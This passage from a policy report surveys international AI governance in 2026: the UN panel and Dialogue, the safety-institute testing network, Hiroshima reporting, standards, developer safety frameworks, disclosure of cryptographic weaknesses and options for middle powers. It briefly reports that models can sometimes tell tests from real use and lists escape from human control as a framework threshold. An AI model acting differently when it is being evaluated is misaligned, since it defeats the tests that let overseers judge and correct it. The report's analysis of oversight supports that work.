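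The governments that created the panel caused some of its other weaknesses. They gave it no budget, so it had to find donors. Oweke writes that these governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. The head of that office still coordinates the secretariat.

### One more session and a new Secretary-General

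The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must hold negotiations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. This would be the first text from the Dialogue that governments have agreed.

According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a Brookings discussion in July noted that the panel has three years while the Dialogue has only one more session. Their legal positions are slightly more even, because the resolution provides for the Dialogue to meet every year, although it sets locations only for 2026 and 2027. It also allows the Assembly to decide the future of both bodies at the review, during the session that begins in September 2027. The panel at least has members in place, with terms until 11 February 2029.

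If the Dialogue lapsed, the panel would lose the meeting where it must present its annual report. It could still brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, but ministers and companies would have less reason to attend. The short time before the review also affects the negotiations. A government that dislikes a proposal can wait, while supporters may accept a weak text because it helps them argue for renewal.

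Guterres, who has promoted both bodies, leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor will have four months before the New York session. The new Secretary-General cannot change the resolution or dismiss the panel's members, but will decide how much staff time and political attention the work gets, and will recommend the next 40 experts if the Assembly renews the panel. Guterres has also proposed a global fund for AI, which will need a new advocate. The United States can use its Security Council veto to block any candidate for Secretary-General, so his successor may well be more careful than Guterres about calling for global rules. The successor will also have limited money, because many member states pay their UN dues late or only in part.

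### A coordinator or a place to talk

One participant in the Brookings discussion described the UN's most plausible role as the "conductor of an orchestra". On this view, the UN should use its relationships with existing institutions to connect their work rather than write new frameworks. A standards body, a regional organisation and a safety institute would then not each have to start from nothing. Diplomats who met a week before the Assembly's vote also warned against duplicating other forums and wanted concrete results from the Dialogue, "even if incremental", according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026).

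Sceptics can point to the wording of the resolution, under which the Dialogue is to discuss, share and facilitate. The Dialogue has no power to assign work, settle a conflict between two standards or ask a developer for a document. Some proposals would give a UN agency such powers, but governments have not agreed to any. UN agencies also struggle to coordinate with each other. Oweke describes them lobbying governments for mandates at each other's expense. The Dialogue, an ITU summit, a forum on the information society and the new Commission all met in Geneva within a few days.

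Rivalry between the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, makes coordination even harder. China's WAICO lists support for the UN among its tasks, while the United States calls the panel and the Dialogue an overreach. The UN would therefore find it easier to coordinate with Chinese-led bodies than with American-led ones, which could make Washington trust the UN even less.

The sceptics are closer to the truth about the Dialogue so far. Its first year produced a well-attended meeting and a non-binding summary. These still have some value for the 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that the panel's report describes as absent from the major discussions on AI governance. The panel has achieved more, because governments can already use its report without waiting for others to agree. For the Dialogue to become a coordinator, its participants would have to agree in 2027 on a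 few specific tasks, such as writing a common definition of an AI incident or developing shared tests in neglected languages, and name the institutions that will do them.

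## Shared testing, reporting and technical standards

Engineers and officials began working on shared tests and common definitions well before the UN Dialogue first met. They do this work in government institutes, at the OECD and in standards committees. American experts still take part in most of it, although the US government rejects global governance of AI.

### The network of AI safety institutes

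The network of institutes that governments planned in Seoul in 2024 first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has never been a member, and Kenya is the only member that has also joined WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation.

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the Trump administration turned its American counterpart into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven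 forward*.

All three bodies have dropped the word "safety", and the network's purpose has shifted too. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) presents testing as a way to "build trust and support confident adoption", which is close to how American officials talk about AI. The change probably helped keep the United States in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote two months later that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

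The United States gave up the network's chair but kept much of its influence over the network's guidance, which builds on a NIST draft and refers readers to it for much of the detail. Britain coordinates the network and supplies tools, including Inspect, free software with many public tests already installed. The American and British institutes both examine unreleased models by arrangement with developers. In late 2024 they jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

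### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint testing exercises, which focused more on how to test models than on which is safest. In the first, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in method could change the results.

Singapore led the second joint test, which compared two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and had both people and an AI model grade the answers. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the automated grader varied with the language and the type of harm. A good result in English therefore may not hold in Swahili.

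The third exercise, in 2025, covered AI agents, with tasks on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Results in such tests depend heavily on settings such as the number of attempts allowed. If a model has a one in five chance of completing a hacking task on each attempt, an institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure, while an institute that allows ten independent attempts will see at least one success 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A minister who read both reports might think they described different models, even though neither institute had made a mistake.

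The network's first guidance document, finished in July 2026, deals with this problem. It advises evaluators to grade every model's answers by the same criteria, but notes that they may need to vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. It also warns against tests that have become too easy, a problem the UN panel raised as well.

But NAAIMES limits the guidance to automated tests that others have already built. It leaves out tests of safeguards, most problems specific to testing agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. Governments would need most of these to judge a catastrophic risk, so the ten members have agreed on the easier part so far. They plan to turn to agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*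 (2026).

*G7 France*, a collection of articles on the Évian summit of June 2026, notes that there is no agreed international standard for testing the safety of AI agents before release. It proposes that G7 governments accept each other's assessments for high-risk uses. This would save developers from repeating tests in seven countries, but a government should accept a foreign result only if it trusts the method, so the guidance on agents has to come first.

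China is meanwhile gathering its own partners. Tanner and colleagues report that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, used the Geneva meetings in July to invite organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity for evaluating models. Two groups of testers could check each other's work, but they could also produce results that can't be compared. Participants in the Brookings discussion that month thought the United States and China might split over standards for agents.

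### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park in 2023 also asked for a scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN panel, has led the report from the start. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with an advisory panel of nominees from about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. Britain and China backed the second edition. The United States, which had backed the first, commented on drafts but declined to support the final text.

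The 2026 edition reported that models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use, as the UN panel later did. It also found that several developers added safeguards before releasing models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

The United States did not sign the report, but that seems to have made little difference to who uses it. Officials can borrow its definitions whether or not the American government endorsed it. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that California drew on the report for the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, and that the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law. They also said that New York and California have coordinated on what counts as an AI incident, which the American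 and Chinese governments have not yet done publicly.

### The Hiroshima form and the Évian summit

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. It lists eleven actions, including assessing risks before and after release, sharing information about incidents, protecting models against theft, labelling AI-made content and contributing to technical standards. The OECD turned these actions into a questionnaire in February 2025. Companies describe their practices in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

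The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* also counts 25 reporting organisations as of 4 May 2026, so participation does not seem to have grown since. Nobody checks the answers. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD lists companies on its website under the Hiroshima brand but does not treat this as an endorsement or certification.

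Critics want someone to review the reports closely. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* proposes a council drawn from several sectors to review the answers and identify the best practices. In February 2026, T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* asked the G7 for common risk indicators and peer review. Indicators would help most, because figures such as the share of harmful requests that got past the safeguards are much easier to compare than descriptions of a "robust" process.

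The update of 28 May 2026, version 2.0, instead made the form shorter and easier for small firms. It has separate questions for firms that build models and those that only use them, and it covers agents. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organisations had promised to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but also the retailer Zalando, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which had pledged to take part in the first round, are not on the launch list, though they can still report at any time. The new form will probably produce many more reports, but if the aim is to learn about frontier models, these don't make up for the absence of two of the leading developers.

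Three weeks later the G7 leaders met at Évian in France and adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the Hiroshima process in the leaders' texts. The omission does not necessarily mean that anyone objected to the process. Still, a voluntary scheme depends partly on leaders asking companies to join, and these leaders had a chance to ask when they had lunch with the companies' chief executives.

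PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an American-led coalition to set rules and standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei reportedly wanted it to cover access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. Five days earlier, the Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models. The lunch where the executives made the proposal produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

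Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer if governments and civil society get seats and someone can enforce the resulting standards. The second condition is harder to meet because the companies would share oversight with governments, and a government that has agreed to a company's draft may find it awkward to punish that company for following it too loosely.

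### How a standard makes a legal duty testable

A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to build, measure or manage something. Laws need standards because legislators write in general terms. The EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy", which is too vague for a company to test against.

In a trial, software that sorts job applications might wrongly reject 10 percent of the qualified applicants from one group and 15 percent from another. Even if the software treated both groups alike, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than a quarter of trials with 100 qualified applicants per group, but in fewer than one in a thousand trials with 1,000 per group. A standard can set the minimum sample size, define "wrongly rejects" and specify which records to keep, so that the company and an inspector who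 repeat the trial should get about the same result. It may still leave open how large a gap is acceptable, which is more a political choice than a technical one.

In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the high-risk rules by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI missed the deadline, which became the official reason for postponing those rules. Participants in the July discussion at Brookings counted the approval of the committee's first standard among the summer's "wins". But a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

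Global standards work started earlier and requires less of companies. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, has written AI standards since 2017, with both American and Chinese experts. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible, how often managers review the risks, and how they correct mistakes. An accredited auditor can certify that a company has such a process, but the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. Europe could not simply adopt this standard for the AI Act, because the standard lets an organisation set its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights.

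ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for auditors of AI management systems. The six companies in the White House Accord could use it to choose their outside auditors, although it doesn't cover tests of a model's dangerous capabilities.

Who writes the standards also matters. Wyckoff (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, considers standards bodies a key part of AI governance and wants broader access to them, especially for low- and middle-income countries. Brookings (2024) had warned that governments that push their own strategies too hard can damage a system that works because researchers and engineers drive it from below. Both concerns are reasonable. A regulator in Lesotho cannot pay staff to sit on committees for years, as large companies can. Help with travel and training would widen access without giving governments control of the drafting.

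### One safety framework, three sets of requirements

A hypothetical American developer with annual revenue of $2 billion sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. It wants a single safety framework that it can use everywhere. The framework sets thresholds for three dangers: help with biological weapons, hacking, and escape from human control. It also describes how the company tests each model before release and protects the model's weights, and it names the executive in charge. The company then compares the framework with the Code's safety and security chapter, California's SB 53 and the Hiroshima form.

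| Subject | EU Code | California's SB 53 | Hiroshima form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers and thresholds | Must cover all three, plus harmful manipulation | Must cover all three; manipulation is not on the list | Describe how the company identifies risks |
| Tests before release | Required, normally with outside evaluators; full report to the AI Office | Required; published summary says how far outsiders took part | Describe the tests |
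| Protection of weights | Required, against a stated level of attacker | Company describes its own measures and must follow them | Describe the measures |
| Responsible people | Required | Required | Describe the arrangements |
| Models in internal use | Partly covered | Regular summaries to the state, by default every three months | Not a separate subject |
| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Describe the procedure |
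| Labels on AI-made content | Outside this chapter | Not covered | Describe the methods |

The framework needs a section on manipulation for the EU and one on internal use for California. The Hiroshima form adds questions on labelling, research and wider social benefits, which the company can answer from other documents. The company can use most of the text for all three, and a lawyer could probably finish the additions in a few weeks.

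The three texts list very similar topics, but their differences matter more when something goes wrong. Suppose thieves copy the model's weights, and nobody has yet been harmed. The Code requires the company to tell the AI Office within five days of learning of the theft. SB 53 counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so the company may not have to report it to California at all. The next annual update to the company's Hiroshima form might include a general paragraph about security.

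Companies' own documents have thus become a common minimum for what a large developer writes about, but not yet for how safe a model must be. One company may set its threshold for biological weapons at real help to a novice, while another may set it at help that even an expert could not get elsewhere. Both may be acceptable, because California and the Code let each company choose its own level. The minimum can also fall. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

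Outsiders also struggle to tell whether a company follows its own written policies. Participants in the Brookings discussion complained that they saw little of developers' internal practices beyond published frameworks and the reports that accompany models. Rivals have occasionally learned more, as when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. That comparison was possible because one team ran the same tests on both companies' models, which none of the three texts requires.

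### Who learned of the cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and do not immediately threaten the public. The newer American "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these flaws. The companies did not name the affected algorithms.

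| Date | Who learned | Route |
|---|---|---|
| From the summer of 2026 | The NSA and CAISI | Private reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Classified channels from its American partner |
| 2 December | The public, in outline | Statement by the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office |
| 5 December | The public, with two companies' names | The companies' joint statement |

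The first row comes from VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), which reports that the companies told officials they had made unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration then asked them to pause this work, but it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies' reports to officials in the summer may not have covered exactly the weaknesses they announced in December, since the joint statement withholds the dates of discovery.

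Anthropic has handled less sensitive findings more openly. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a deliberately weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected a system in use. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), Anthropic showed its work on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards, to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it in late November. The companies have mentioned no outside reviewers for the December findings, which concern algorithms in current use.

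The British agency had limited independence. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but he referred questions to the NSA about who had made it and why the details were secret (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

No public account mentions an early warning to the EU, Japan or the other members of the testing network, even though CAISI belongs to it. Governments seldom announce classified briefings, so some members may have received one. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe's cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of their own digital security. China presumably heard nothing in advance, since officials worried that it might steal the work,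 and the incident channel agreed in September may not cover laboratory discoveries.

There is a good case for keeping the methods secret. When researchers find a flaw in a program, they normally tell its maker, wait for a repair and then publish. A flaw in mathematics has no single maker, and the only repair is for everybody to change algorithms, which takes years. Publishing the methods now would help attackers throughout that time. A bank in Lisbon or Nairobi can already learn from the public warning that it should move to the post-quantum standards.

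The bank still does not know how quickly to act. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027, from a date several years away. The NCSC, which also knows more than the public does, has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority British systems. These dates may be compatible, since a technology company can change its systems faster than a power grid can, but outsiders have to guess. Allied agencies could give their own banks and utilities better advice if the US government told them which algorithms to replace first, which it could do without revealing the method.

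The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that the NSA is considering security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography and limits on what commercial users can do. Clearances would make theft harder, but they could also shut out many of the foreign researchers who work at American developers and close some of the informal routes by which other countries learn what the models can do. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as "like a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has already rejected or pulled back several of them. Foreign testers do not know which models those were or what the NSA found.

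## What middle powers can do together

Governments that depend on the United States or China for chips, models and warnings have an obvious reason to pool their resources. In AI policy, a middle power is a state with significant economic or technical strength that cannot match either country in every area of AI. Schwab and colleagues count a country as a middle power if it matters as a market or a regulator but hosts no frontier developer. France and Canada come closest to hosting one, but by published estimates, their leading developers, Mistral and Cohere, have not yet trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

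### What the group holds

Among the middle powers, the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korea makes more than 60 percent of the world's memory chips. Factories in Japan, South Korea and Germany have decades of records of how machines behave and fail, which no developer can collect from the internet. The EU has a large market and a regulator that can impose fines, and Britain has one of the two most experienced testing institutes. Several of these countries also have good enough relations with both great powers to host them together, as Britain, France and India each did at an AI summit.

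The group lacks leading processors and models. Its members could respond by building some capacity together, agreeing on common rules for foreign developers, or offering to mediate, but so far they have mostly agreed on texts.

### Agreements and money so far

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of government leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video, which produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch version, published a day later as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral also signed. The United States, China, Google and Meta did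 not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They will publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers promise to be able to shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording on accidents is much weaker, since the signatories only see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

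CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak. That is fair, because it sets no shared limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty, and does not specify who will run the repository. But the meeting brought heads of government together to discuss the dangers of frontier models, which the AI summits had stopped doing, and it got promises from American developers even though the American government did not sign. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, when it holds the presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

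Joint funding is rarer. In July 2025 the British and Canadian safety institutes backed a £15 million fund for alignment research, with charities and companies including Amazon and Anthropic. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea also contribute staff and tests to the network of safety institutes. India is not in that network and has not signed the Paris Call. It announced a technology partnership with Australia and Canada in November 2025 that covers AI, but its largest commitments, the New Delhi summit and Pax Silica, involve the United States.

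Canada has been the most explicit about its strategy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* describes how the country gave up on a comprehensive AI law after its bill died in January 2025. The government now builds computing capacity at home, legislates against specific harms and joins a different coalition for each issue, which Prime Minister Mark Carney calls "variable geometry". The government has committed C$2 billion to computing, and Meta is putting C$13 billion into a single data centre in Alberta.

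The regional bodies have also agreed on non-binding texts. The African Union's executive council endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji point out that its list of risks differs from Europe's. It includes bias and unemployment, but also electronic waste, data centres that threaten water supplies, and the erosion of indigenous knowledge. They call the strategy non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding African instrument. About 13 of the Union's 55 members had national strategies or draft policies by July 2025. At a summit in Kigali that April, African governments also backed an AI fund that aims to raise $60 billion from public, private and charitable sources.

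Ministers from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN endorsed a voluntary guide to AI governance in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later. Most ASEAN members have since joined WAICO, while Singapore helped found Pax Silica. Voluntary guidance may be the most that such a divided group can agree on. A regional body could still save its smaller members a lot of work. If one African institute tested medical translation tools in Swahili, Hausa and Amharic and published the results, health ministries across the continent could use those results.

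### Pooling the parts that need scale

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty" for Europe, Japan and South Korea. They would share what is too expensive for one country, such as large training runs, computing power, testing and some datasets. Each would keep control over applications, language and deployment. Members would still buy from American companies, but would have alternatives at enough points so that no single supplier could dictate terms.

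Brookings advises middle powers against building another general chatbot, because Chinese open-weight models are nearly as good and cost almost nothing to obtain. It prefers AI for machines and industry, where American companies are less entrenched. China is also very strong there, with 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, so middle powers would lose a contest on price. They should therefore concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and defence, where a regulator may refuse a Chinese control system however cheap it is. Factories could help train a shared model without handing over their data. In federated training, each factory trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model.

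Japan's Noetra project is the proposed starting point. Forty-four companies and organisations have invested in it, and researchers and engineers from firms such as Sony, Honda and Preferred Networks take part. Noetra plans a multimodal model for around fiscal year 2028 and a model for robots for around 2030. South Korea would be the other anchor in Asia. Its government supports several competing consortia that build national models, and the research group Epoch AI lists four Korean models from the first half of 2026 as notable. The UN panel counted 13 notable models from outside the United States and China in 2025, and eight of them were Korean, though a notable model can be well behind the frontier.

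Europe would bring money and customers. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It offered up to €10 billion in EU and national funds and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). These sums are consistent with the Commission's estimate that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion (cited in Open Future, 2026, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*). But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the money actually committed at about €1 billion.

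No bids for the AI gigafactories had come in by October, and the European Commission extended the deadline to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Investors may have needed more time to raise such large sums. They may also doubt that European customers will use all the computing capacity, given that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China.

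The American companies Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are together expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, or about $1.9 billion a day.

| Project | Size | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, public and private money | €30 billion (about $34 billion) | 18 days of the five companies' spending |
| Public money only | €10 billion | 6 days |
| Money committed by July | About €1 billion | 14 hours |
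| Noetra's planned cluster | About 27,500 Nvidia processors | Just over a quarter of one gigafactory |

The comparison makes Europe look stronger than it is, because the €30 billion covers several years and the first gigafactories will not open until about mid-2028. Europe cannot match the American companies, but it could still build good software for running a railway, which needs far less computing power. Yet Brookings thinks even its narrower plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and that existing European and national funds could supply only tens of billions.

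Middle powers could promise to buy a set amount of AI from the group's suppliers, who could then borrow against the contracts, as Airbus did with its launch orders. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction work a year, and the entire public share of the gigafactory tender equals half a percent of that.

As a hypothetical example, suppose governments sign ten-year contracts worth €20 billion a year, or one percent of EU public purchasing, and suppliers have a fifth of this revenue left to repay loans after running costs. At 6 percent interest, that €4 billion a year could repay a loan of about €29 billion, roughly enough to finance a second gigafactory programme. Finding the one percent would be harder than it sounds, since much of the EU's €2 trillion in public purchasing goes to things like roads and medicines. Governments would also have to accept systems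 that may at first be worse than American ones.

None of this money removes the dependence on American chips. Noetra and the gigafactories plan to run on them, so Washington could delay either by withholding a licence. Brookings suggests buying processors jointly, stockpiling them, supporting Samsung and Japan's Rapidus as manufacturers, and holding open-weight models in reserve. It admits that these steps would not close the gap. Chips go out of date within a few years, so it makes more sense to install the stockpiled ones than to leave them in a warehouse, and to agree in advance which hospitals and utilities get priority if new deliveries stop.

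### One set of rules around the EU

Agreeing on common rules costs middle powers much less than building data centres. In *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), published by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies, the law professor Pierre Larouche recommends that the EU form a "credible countermodel" with Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and similar countries. He starts from two things a government can influence: the state's control over AI and the concentration of private power in a few firms. He thinks the United States has moved closer to China's approach by using its companies as instruments of national strategy. Middle powers cannot do that, because the strongest companies are outside their jurisdiction.

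Larouche therefore wants moderate regulation combined with more competition, so that neither a government nor a handful of firms decides how the technology develops. The EU would contribute its AI Act and its competition law, which can weaken dominant firms in a way that Canada or Singapore could not alone. Its partners would add influence and markets. He thinks their aims are already close enough for them to cooperate, even though most of the partners prefer guidance to legislation.

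That last difference is larger than Larouche allows. Schwab and colleagues found that middle powers "converge on form, but diverge on force". They found that binding law is scarce and that almost no body set up to evaluate AI has the power to act on its results. If the partners met halfway, Europe might end up with weaker rules before anyone else had stronger ones. Larouche would also play down the AI Act's reach across all sectors. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported the project, might welcome that, but they would hardly welcome his call for tougher competition enforcement, so sponsorship does not explain his conclusions.

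Dispersing private power also has drawbacks. Larouche acknowledges that governments find it harder to monitor many developers than a few. He encourages open-weight models to reduce the big firms' power, but nobody can withdraw such a model if it proves dangerous after release.

Still, a larger market would give the group more influence over developers, though it would do little to spread safeguards that delay a release. The hypothetical developer in the discussion of European rules earned $500 million a month, $100 million of it in Europe. If the countries with common rules accounted for $200 million instead, the developer would apply their safeguards worldwide as long as these cost less than about 1.7 percent of sales, up from 1.25 percent. Releasing the model three months late in those countries, with a separate version, would cost it $728 million instead of $419 million. Waiting everywhere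 would still cost more than twice that, so if the countries required slow tests, the developer would delay the model only there.

The partners could begin by sharing the safety reports that developers already submit. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. Under such agreements, officials in London, Ottawa and Tokyo could read the same reports as the small evaluation unit in the EU's AI Office, and the teams could divide the work of checking them. The part ​ner countries would not need new legislation on frontier models to do this.

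### Certifying models for rivals

American and Chinese officials cannot inspect each other's models, but a third country might do it for both. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that this gives some middle powers influence. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large model behaves as it does, so people have to rely on audits, certificates and records, much as regulators have approved drugs based on trials and monitoring without fully knowing how the drugs worked. This reliance gives authority to whoever runs procedures that others trust. Tran calls the likely candidates "technological swing states", which have technical ability and close ties to both powers.

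Her examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. South Korea delays choosing sides. More than half of its chip exports went to China in 2024, and it obtained American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment. Singapore cooperates with each power on selected subjects and writes procedures that fit several systems, such as the OECD's principles, ISO standards and ASEAN's data rules. India redirects the debate. As host of the G20 in 2023, it moved attention from caution towards development and inclusion.

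In these cases, middle powers protected their room for manoeuvre, but none of them certified anything for Washington and Beijing. South Korea's waivers served its own companies and depended on American goodwill. India got both powers to endorse the New Delhi declaration, but only with a text that does not mention safety or risk. Singapore has the best claim to that role, because it runs a testing institute and led the network's trial in ten languages. Yet all three countries have joined Pax Silica and none has joined WAICO, so Beijing may not consider them neutral. Tran uses networks as a way of thinking about influence and does not claim to have proved what causes it.

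Neutrality matters at least as much as technical skill. Suppose the United States and China agree not to release the weights of any model above a certain hacking score, and a Singaporean institute tests each model in a sealed laboratory and reports only a pass or a fail. The test catches 90 percent of models over the limit, but Chinese officials see a 20 percent chance that the institute would pass an American model under pressure from Washington. They would then put the chance that an American model over the limit passes at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent. Complete trust in the institute would cut this to 10 percent, whereas a perfect test would cut it only to 20 percent.

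A second laboratory might help more than a better test. If an institute that Beijing fully trusts, perhaps in Brazil, ran an equally good test and the model had to pass both, the figure would fall to about 3 percent, provided the two tests miss different things. Each developer would still have to take its most valuable files to a foreign laboratory. Certifying finished products or the records of a company's safety process would be easier to arrange, but the other side would learn less from it.

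### Rivalry and retaliation

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues examine, doubts that any of this can restrain frontier developers. He argues that countries without such developers suffer AI's disruption but receive few of its gains, and that their attempts to regulate developers abroad are now counterproductive. He would have them govern how people and companies use models instead. Brookings' side replies that its plan already does much of this, since it starts with the customer. A health service can decide what its hospitals install without any power over a laboratory in California. Leicht's objection is stronger against a common rulebook for developers, which the EU would have to enforce.

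Members of the group also compete with each other. European governments argue over who will host the data centres and whose companies will build them, and Japan and South Korea distrust each other over technology transfer. Brookings compares two European precedents. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, a balance sheet and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, an attempt at a European data and cloud system, had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

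Brookings proposes giving countries access in proportion to what they contribute and requiring a supermajority for large spending decisions, so that no member can dominate or block decisions. But if votes followed money and Europe paid half, a two-thirds rule would give Europe a veto. Counting each European state separately would remove the veto, but it would bring their disputes over sites and contracts into every vote.

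The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" suggests that Washington could retaliate. It could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips or use its military alliances to discourage members. Brookings argues that both sides have a reason for restraint because they depend on each other in the chip supply chain, but it advises the group against using its own supplies as a threat.

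The United States and China are more likely to tolerate some joint projects than others. The United States belongs to the testing network, so it has little reason to punish members for publishing results in a common format. Contracts that favour European suppliers over Amazon or Microsoft would take money from American companies, and may also break world trade rules on public purchasing unless governments can justify them on security grounds. China could also object if those contracts exclude its robots.

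### Leadership without either great power

Middle powers can convene governments and companies on their own, and the Paris Call suggests they can do so on frontier risks. They can also write rules for their own markets, though only the EU currently has a legal requirement that developers test their models.

Middle powers can do more together to gather and share information about AI models. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, so a shared programme could test every major Chinese one in a dozen languages and publish the results. Closed models are harder, because Britain's AI institute could share its findings with partner countries only if its agreements with developers allowed it.

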